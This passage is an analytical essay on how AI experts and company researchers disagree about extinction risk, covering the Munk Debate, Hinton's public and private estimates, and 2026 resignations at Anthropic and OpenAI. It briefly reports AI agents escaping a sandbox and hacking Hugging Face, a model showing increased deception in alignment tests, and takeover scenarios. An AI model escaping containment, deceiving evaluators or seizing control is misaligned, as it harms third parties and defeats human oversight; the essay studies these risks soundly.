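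The debate about AI and relationships shows that the method can find conflicts over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its AI companion made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human contact more. He did not dispute Kuyda's figure. The models classed all three of their disagreements as conflicts over values, including one that Huberman had left unstated.

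But the models add a value judgment only when the argument needs one. A guest can conclude that superintelligence is decades away without an opinion on how much risk is acceptable, so the models wouldn't need to add one. The adversarial collaboration has a similar limit, since its main question was about the probability of a catastrophe.

Values matter more when people decide what to do about AI than when they predict what it will do. Suppose two engineers both put the chance of extinction at 5%. One wants to continue because AI might cure diseases that kill millions, and the other wants to stop because he thinks no benefit could justify that risk. Comparing their reasons for the 5% would not reveal their disagreement about whether to continue. The podcast study is fairly good evidence that differences in values don't explain why guests' predictions differ, but such differences could still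 be part of the wider dispute over AI risk.

### Making opponents answer each other

An interview lets a guest ignore opponents or describe their views in a way they would reject. LeCun could compare AI to turbojets without having to say what would happen if the first serious AI failure left no chance to correct it. Yampolskiy could demand a guarantee of permanent safety without having to explain why AI should need one when other technologies don't. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that if people talked directly to each other, they might clear up some of the disagreements the study found and discover new ones.

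In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought two opponents together on 27 November 2026. They were Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027*. They already knew each other's positions, so neither man's opinion is likely to come from ignorance of the other's arguments. In a conversation published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil recalled a similar discussion with Kokotajlo and another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, in November 2023.

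Both had also appeared on Patel's show before, each with an ally. For *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel interviewed Erdil with his business partner Tamay Besiroglu, who shared his doubts about an intelligence explosion. Patel had interviewed Kokotajlo with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In those episodes, only Patel could argue the other side.

Patel opened the November episode by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to "kill us all within the next few years" and that Erdil did not. He asked Erdil why extreme superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. Erdil said the main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion driven only by more efficient use of a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thought the evidence for such a singularity was too weak to justify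 much confidence, and he put the chance of one happening within three years at 10–20%.

Patel then asked Kokotajlo why he put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo first corrected the introduction. He thought misaligned AI systems would probably be in control in a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially, not that everyone would probably be dead by then. The correction matters because people can lose control of AI and survive, and because his forecast assumed that the companies would not slow down. Patel follows the subject closely and had interviewed Kokotajlo before, yet his introduction left out both points, so someone who heard only the introduction would have thought Kokotajlo's view was more extreme than it was.

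Kokotajlo then turned to how soon companies would fully automate AI research, which he thought slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. This partly sidestepped Erdil's doubt about whether automated research would speed up so dramatically without more computing power. On that point, Kokotajlo said a large acceleration was more likely than not, but admitted some uncertainty. Erdil's answer was also incomplete, because he called the evidence insufficient without saying what evidence would be enough.

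They still agreed on more than Patel had expected. According to Patel's summary, both thought the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one meant society needed a serious plan. They agreed that hostility towards China was a mistake if the world would need a treaty on superintelligence. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

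Erdil had made his biggest concession before the debate started, so the debate can't have caused it, though Kokotajlo may have influenced him over the years. In the earlier interview, Erdil and Besiroglu had expected AGI in 2045 or later and had not found an intelligence explosion plausible. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave an intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance.

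Patel's summary also makes the two men's estimates look closer than they were. It gives Erdil's as about 20% before 2029, although Erdil had said 10–20% over three years. If Erdil's estimate is taken as 10%, Kokotajlo's is at least five times as high, not two and a half times. Koçak and colleagues' models also worked from summaries, and could have made similar small changes without the students noticing.

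The 82% figure measures how often opposed guests contradicted each other, but not how far apart they were. If one guest says an intelligence explosion is likely and another says it is unlikely, the models in the podcast study would probably record a conflict, just as they did for LeCun and Yampolskiy. Yet Erdil and Kokotajlo thought their difference was modest.

Patel, the host, was not neutral either. Three days earlier, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he had defended his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. He began the debate by telling Erdil that he and the previous guest, Paul Christiano, had already explained why superintelligence might come soon. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, had appeared alone in *We could be 12 months away* (2026), speaking as a private citizen. Erdil therefore had to go first,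 though a sceptical host might have started with Kokotajlo. He also had to answer Patel and Christiano as well as Kokotajlo, his official opponent.

An episode can also be called a debate without including a real opponent. In September, Patel invited three researchers from what he called "openish companies" for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), because he wanted to hear in detail what was happening at the frontier. Researchers at more secretive companies would have found it harder to take part, whatever their views.

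Erdil is also a mild sceptic. He gives superintelligence a 10–20% chance within three years, so he already accepts much of what Kokotajlo says. Their friendly conversation therefore can't show what would happen if LeCun had to answer Yampolskiy. LeCun's public exchanges with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are a harder test, because their views are much further apart.

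## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on one another's views

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. They have known one another for decades. LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, and Bengio, who was almost the only person at his university studying neural networks, met them both through conferences. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio began warning that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun has not joined them. All three know the technology well, so each has had to explain their disagreement by something other than ignorance of it.

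### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, aged 75. When a newspaper implied that he had left to criticise the company, he replied on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. NDTV's 2026 report *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* also gives freedom to speak as his reason.

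Few researchers have said as plainly as Hinton that a job limited what they could say, and he said it of Google, an employer he admired. But his fear seems to have been recent. In a June 2023 interview with the Canadian news site The Hub, LeCun said Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier, when he realised that human-level AI might be 20 years away rather than 50 or 100. If LeCun had the dates right, Hinton kept quiet about his new worry for a month or two at most. For most of his time at Google, he was more likely silent because he thought the danger was remote.

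Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian report on an interview with the Guardian, says Hinton rejects the idea that he is a prophet of doom but now feels a duty to use his reputation to speak out.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio changed his mind in the same few months. He told an ACM podcast (2024) that he had expected AI to need at least ten years, and perhaps several decades, to master language. ChatGPT did it much sooner, mainly because its developers used more data and computing power. Bengio told The Hub that he didn't know when AI would overtake people, but that even 20 years would be a short time to prepare, given how little the world had done about climate change in several decades.

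On the podcast, Bengio explained his fear with a story about a grizzly bear in a cage. The bear behaves well because its trainers reward it with fish, but it wants the fish, not their approval. If it ever learns to open the cage, it will take the fish and then make sure nobody can lock it up again. Bengio's point was that nobody knows how to build a cage that a cleverer animal couldn't open. The story combines the alignment problem with instrumental convergence, since the bear wants power only as a way of getting fish.

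Bengio had met such arguments long before 2023. In a comment under von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a writer who is evidently Bengio says he had been reading a few AI safety papers for about a decade. He told The Hub that he should have paid more attention to the link between intelligence and power. In an August 2023 post on his website, he wrote that he had found it hard to accept that work he had believed would benefit humanity might do great harm. He suspected that other researchers found this hard too.

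Bengio's account fits badly with Field's idea that sceptics mainly lack familiarity with the safety literature, because he knew some of it and stayed calm until AI itself changed. It fits better with the saying Habryka cited, that people can't understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it, although Bengio was a professor and seems to have been protecting his life's work, not his pay. Still, his memory of his own reluctance is weak evidence about anyone else's. LeCun has invested just as much of his life in the field, but that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

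Bengio has since become chair of the International AI Safety Report. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes that the 2026 edition found today's deployed systems incapable of taking control of humanity. Bengio worries about later systems. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and in October he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

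### LeCun's case

LeCun often sounds contemptuous of the whole subject. In June 2023, Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun considered an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". But he also has arguments, only some of which appear in the podcast study's map of his premises.

In the Hub interview, he objected to the idea that AGI might simply emerge. He said engineers will have to build it deliberately and will run early versions in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where they can switch them off. Returning to his turbojet comparison, he said nobody can yet show how to make human-level AI safe because nobody has invented it, just as nobody in 1930 could have made a turbojet safe. If a safe version turns out to be impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He pointed out that people in the 1950s seriously considered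 nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then gave them up as too dangerous.

LeCun supported his claim that the wish to dominate comes from being a social species by contrasting baboons and chimpanzees with orangutans, which he said have no wish to dominate anyone. He added that even among humans, those who seek power are not usually the smartest. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine would be ambitious by nature, but a weaker one to Bengio, who uses the example of a bear that has no ambition and only wants fish.

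In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". At least one OpenAI safety researcher agrees that the security was poor. But in 2023, LeCun had cited sandboxes and careful developers as reasons not to worry, and this incident is evidence that even a leading company doesn't always prevent preventable accidents. His description of the agents also fits the standard example of the alignment problem, in which a machine does exactly what someone asked, with results nobody wanted.

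LeCun's most important claim may be one he shares with those who worry about AI risk. He told The Hub that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and would still be unsafe if enlarging them produced human-level intelligence, which he didn't believe it would. He expected more controllable systems to replace them within five years and had a design in mind, but admitted that nobody had built it and that he didn't know whether it would work. His confidence therefore depended heavily on a technical forecast. With about eighteen months of the five years left, language models are far more capable and still dominate the field. If he is wrong about how capable they can become, his own argument that they are unsafe is a reason for alarm.

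*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French summary of LeCun's position, says he still thinks that language models don't understand the real world and that expecting superintelligence from them soon is an illusion. After twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, he founded AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out.

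### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a public debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. Bengio's debate partner was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a call for a pause in AI development. LeCun's was Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

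Tegmark had told The Hub before the debate that AI could destroy humanity in three ways. A system might pursue a goal that clashed with human interests, or a murderous person might use an obedient system. The third way, which he thought people discussed too little, was competition. Companies, armies and governments that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't, until people controlled nothing and nobody needed them. LeCun's point about dominance doesn't answer this argument, because people would be handing over power without any machine trying to take it. According to von Wendt's summary of the debate, LeCun replied that AI would always be docile and would make people stronger.

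LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a good deal. LeCun thought that machines would one day be more intelligent than people and that engineers would keep them under control. Mitchell thought such machines were nowhere near, because language models learn only from text, have no experience of the world and don't want anything. She thought misuse was the only plausible way AI could cause a catastrophe, but expected society's many layers of institutions and technology to withstand it. LeCun feared that too much caution would stifle innovation, and Mitchell that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing.

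Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email. Support for the motion was 61% in the first figures to circulate and 64% after correction. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

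The three-point swing is weak evidence. Nobody outside Munk Debates seems to know how many people voted by email, and if 500 did, chance alone could have moved the result by four points. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from the totals. If 20 people in every 100 had switched from yes to no and 17 from no to yes, the swing would still have been three points. The motion also gave no probability or date, so people with very different estimates could support it, as with the 2023 statement on extinction.

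Von Wendt, who supported the motion and had expected an easy win, suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the risk had made LeCun look moderate by comparison. One reader of the post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, and so would have favoured them in a vote on who argued better. But the reader still moved slightly towards Bengio, because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with.

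### How each explains the others

Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated the debate and conducted the Hub interviews, asked LeCun what he would need to see to become as concerned as Hinton. LeCun didn't say. He first called Hinton an old friend, described Hinton's epiphany, and added that some people who had thought about these questions for much longer had come to a different opinion. He then argued that intelligence doesn't lead to dominance. The story about Hinton is friendly and may well be accurate, but Hinton's new estimate of when human-level AI would arrive was also a reason to worry, and the word "epiphany" makes it sound more like a mood.

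LeCun and Bengio each described the other's views as closer to his own than they were. LeCun said Bengio was more concerned about immediate threats than about AI taking over. Bengio began his own interview by discussing people's misuse of AI, but he then explained how a system might try to preserve itself and control its surroundings. Bengio listed LeCun among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in a few years, although LeCun had told Griffiths that the field still lacked essential components.

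The table includes these replies and several later ones. Some are about people outside the trio, because Hinton and LeCun explain other opponents' views in much the same way.

| Date | Who, and about whom | Reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | LeCun on Hinton | Hinton had an epiphany about timing, but intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate | Psychology, then argument |
| June 2023 | Bengio on researchers who think AGI is decades away | Even 20 years is a short time to prepare | Argument |
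| October 2023 | LeCun to Hinton and Bengio, on Twitter | They are unintentionally helping companies that want to ban open research | Other people's interests |
| 2024 | Hinton on colleagues who worry less | He lowers his public estimate to allow for them | Deference |
| September 2026 | Hinton on Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | Huang wants to sell more chips | Interests |
| October 2026 | LeCun on Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Amodei is "completely deluded" | Psychology |

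Hinton had cited his departure from Google as evidence that warnings about extinction weren't a plot by big technology companies. LeCun replied in October 2023 that other people would profit from what Hinton sincerely believed. This was a claim about the effects of the warnings, not an accusation about Hinton's motives, and it could be true no matter how dangerous AI is.

Critics on both sides point to their opponents' financial interests. LeCun thinks AI companies gain from fear because it leads to rules that smaller rivals can't meet. Hinton told NDTV that people who see no danger at all, like Huang, have a large financial interest in continuing (NDTV Profit, *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*). Von Wendt wondered in 2023 whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job at Meta. LeCun has since left Meta and is as unworried as ever, which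 is some evidence that the job wasn't the reason. Self-interest could still play a part, because his new company is pursuing an alternative to language models and would benefit if people agreed that those models were a dead end.

LeCun's language has become harsher, though the targets are different. He told Forlini that effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, was "super toxic", and that its followers in AI companies had a "paranoia" that led to bad decisions. Forlini notes a Financial Times report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. So the distress is real, but it doesn't show that the fear is paranoid, because people with good reason to expect a catastrophe would also be distressed.

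### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has said he gives a lower figure in public out of deference to colleagues. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, he said he personally put the existential risk above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10–20%. He softened his public view because he treated his colleagues' opinions as evidence, not because he feared an employer or ridicule.

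Giving weight to other experts' opinions can be a sensible way to form a belief, since the average view of several equally well-informed people will often be closer to the truth than any one person's guess. Hinton has complained on Twitter that LeCun gives great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts. LeCun could reply that Hinton and Bengio didn't reach their views independently, since the same chatbot alarmed them both. But he would also have to explain why his estimate is so far below the 2023 survey's median of 5%. In the Munk Debate, he compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

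Averaging causes trouble when people report the average as their own opinion. Suppose Ana privately puts the chance of extinction at 50%, Boris at 20% and Carla at 0%. Their average is about 23%. If all three announce 23%, listeners will think that three experts have independently reached the same answer. They would hear the same thing if all three had believed 23% all along, or if one had believed 70% and the other two 0%. Listeners therefore learn the average but can't tell what each expert believes, or even that the experts disagree.

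Partial deference does less damage if people are open about it. If *x* is a person's private estimate, *m* the group's average and *w* the weight the person gives to that average, the public figure is *r* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*. When everyone sets *w* to one half, Ana says 37%, Boris 22% and Carla 12%. A listener who knows the rule can recover the private estimates with *x* = (*r* − *wm*)/(1 − *w*). This is impossible if *w* is 1 or unknown.

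The average itself becomes wrong when only some people defer. If Ana announces 23% while Boris and Carla state their own views, the public figures are 23%, 20% and 0%, and their average falls to 14%. If Boris then defers too, by averaging the figures he has heard with his own, he will say 14%, and the public average will drop to about 13%. Opinion appears to have moved towards Carla, who never adjusts, even though no new evidence has come in. Something like this could happen if Hinton allows for LeCun's opinion and LeCun doesn't allow for Hinton's. Conference authors mostly don't seem to average in this way, since their survey answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

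An estimate can also be attributed to the wrong person. Von Wendt's summary of the Munk Debate originally gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. The comment evidently by Bengio corrected this. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

Hinton's best-known recent figure is just as hard to interpret. On 9 September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked him on the BBC's Newsnight about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knew how to give a sensible figure. When Derbyshire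 asked how AI could do it, he first said this wasn't worth speculating about, according to The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). When she pressed him for an example, he mentioned engineered viruses and cyberattacks.

He may have meant that 10% was his own estimate, that it was his estimate after allowing for his colleagues' views, or only that someone else's estimate was reasonable. Someone who privately believed 50% could have said the same words. On Newsnight he didn't separate his own estimate from the adjusted one, though he had with METR.

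In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10–20% over the next 30 years. Spread evenly, that would be about 3–7% per decade, so 10% within ten years is a higher estimate. This is consistent with his shortening timeline. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says he once thought such a disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now ten or less. Later that September he again gave a figure of 10–20%, this time to NDTV and for catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction. He called it more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

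Hinton doesn't seem to want people to take the exact figure very seriously. He told CNN that any such estimate is a "wild guess". In a Guardian interview in the autumn of 2026, reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, he said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". A figure of 10% works about as well as 50% for that purpose, but a reader who compares it with the survey median of 5% may conclude that Hinton is only slightly more worried than the typical researcher. His private estimate in 2024 was at least ten times that median.

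## Company researchers who spoke publicly, 2023 to 2026

Hinton was already famous when he left Google, so he could speak freely. Most people who know the leading companies' systems from the inside have more to lose. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that they could sign without giving up their jobs. Bengio signed it, as International Business Times notes, along with Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

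A longer statement would probably have lost some signatories. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Signing it meant accepting a particular remedy, and none of those three company heads signed. The May sentence leaves out how likely extinction is, when it might happen, whether it would be caused by a person using AI to kill or by an AI acting on its own, and what anyone should do about it. Someone who wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence could sign it, and so could someone who meant to build superintelligence before a more careless rival did.

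In a short preface to its one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. It was trying to reduce pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that few others share their view. Afterwards, a worried engineer at OpenAI knew that Sam Altman had signed, and was unlikely to be dismissed as a crank for agreeing with the chief executive. But the statement criticised nobody, so it did not make it easier for the engineer to say that OpenAI itself was careless.

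### Contracts and the letter of 2024

In May 2024, press reports revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Bensinger had explained silence mainly by the fear of seeming odd or disloyal, but a contract like this also silences people who have no such fear. Because the promise was secret, outsiders would notice only that former employees weren't complaining publicly.

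In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They called on companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to support open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

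Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which suggests that current staff thought signing openly could harm them. Outsiders can learn little else from the anonymous signatures, since they can't tell how senior each signer is or what the signer has seen.

Shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. In July 2024, Anthropic said that some of its severance agreements had contained a similar clause, which it would not enforce. These changes met much of the first demand, but confidentiality agreements remained, so staff still could not freely describe unreleased systems.

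They also didn't affect what a company would let its researchers publish. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. This is one former employee's account, but if it is right, some of the softening in AI companies' public statements comes from the employer rather than the researcher.

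### Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, many employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was more specific than the one-sentence statement of 2023. It said that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks. The signers included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to Insider.gr's Greek report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports more than 1,100 signers at the leading companies, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports more than 1,300.

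Jacob Coxon was another signer. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he wrote. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

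In the same post, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. He thought many at OpenAI kept building because they had not really absorbed what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build advanced AI first.

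Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He later added that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves.

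Other company researchers soon spoke publicly too. The table draws on Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Lichtenberg, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

| Who | Position | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade |
| Samuel Marks | Leads research on overseeing AI, Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction or something as bad, perhaps in the next few years |
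| Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic; formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among Wang's peers |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | The fear is real and is not marketing |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Unsure of the chance of literal extinction, but humanity will need luck at the current "terrifying" pace |
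| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

Only Hubinger gave a probability. The others mostly said that they or their colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. Wolfe's reply was more hesitant, but Zeteo included Wolfe in a list of nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon".

News reports also altered Hubinger's figure. 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026), a Hungarian article, presents it as Anthropic's official estimate, though Hubinger had said it was personal. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes the deadline from ten years away to the end of this decade. Nolan compares the figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate of the risk from losing control of AI was also 10%. Hubinger's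 forecast is much more alarming, because the survey question had no deadline and covered more than extinction.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg contrasts this with two earlier resignations. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, got about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's message, and that beliefs can also spread mainly because people hear them repeatedly. So the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was better informed than Leike or Sharma.

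Neither company commented at first. Anthropic later told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. In its reply, Anthropic neither adopted nor disputed Hubinger's estimate.

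### Robinson, Bengio and Christiano

Less than a month later, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the company's rules for deciding when a model is too risky to release. In his Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he attacked the practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that the failures this allows become more serious as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company's approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

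OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to. It had some recent evidence for this. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that on 28 September OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests and shown more deception. Robinson could reply that catching one bad model before release doesn't make the general method safe. The same report says OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make colleagues more careful about what they say.

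Robinson's complaint is easier to check than Coxon's. An outside auditor could find out how long OpenAI's staff had to test each model and how often they asked for more time, but nobody can verify a probability of extinction in this way. Robinson also knew this part of the company's work first-hand. He admitted hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio appealed to company researchers, some of whom he had trained. He again admitted his own past reluctance to see the danger. He said he did not judge those who stayed, and granted that they had information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes came second to making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero,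 the nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build safer AI and, he wrote, needs "people like you". A researcher could agree with him about the danger and still think a company would be worse without its most cautious employees.

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. In November, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this can't be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate. His statements do show that a board member of a leading AI company can speak about the danger as bluntly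 as any employee who resigned.

### Do senior people speak differently in private?

Coxon claimed in one post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and that many senior people hide the strength of their fear from the press. Hubinger replied "Jacob is correct here" to the whole post but went on to explain only the belief, so it is unclear whether he was also endorsing the second claim. Benton's "broadly accurate" is equally unclear. Neither Coxon nor anyone whose reply is in the table named an executive who had told reporters one thing and colleagues another.

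Much of what Hubinger said was already public. Anthropic had acknowledged in March 2023 that nobody knew how to make powerful AI reliably safe, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. In 2025, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Anyone who had followed these statements could have guessed most of what Coxon's colleagues thought. The public's astonishment shows that few people had followed them, but not that anyone had hidden anything.

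But people can soften their words without changing the number they give. "Really, really badly" could refer to a war, a dictatorship or the end of humanity, and a listener may picture the mildest of these. In the same week that Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans, the company's official statement used the phrase "unprecedented risks", which an investor could read without thinking of extinction. This matches the cautious phrasing Coxon described, although the statement came from a spokesperson and may not reflect how any particular executive talks in private.

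The best independent evidence that people inside the companies are privately afraid comes from Axios, whose reporters had been talking with dozens of them for months and found them "increasingly spooked". But Axios doesn't report how many people said what, or compare anyone's private remarks with their public ones, so its reporting supports Coxon's claim about what people believe better than his claim that they conceal it.

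Two costly decisions suggest that the worry is sincere. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra despite a commercial reason to release it. These decisions can't show that anyone describes the worry differently in public than in private. To show that, outsiders would need evidence such as dated internal messages or forecasts to compare with the same person's interviews, and Coxon's posts included none.

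Hinton is still the clearest known case of a researcher whose public estimate of AI risk differed from his private one. He lowered the public figure out of deference to colleagues. An executive who lowered theirs to calm investors would look the same to outsiders, but would have a very different motive.

Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people who speak to the press most often are also the most worried, and have the most worry to tone down in public. He gave no figures, and AI Impacts found no such pattern in the field as a whole. Senior staff at a few leading companies could still differ from other experienced researchers, because they see unreleased systems or because some of them founded those companies out of fear of AI.

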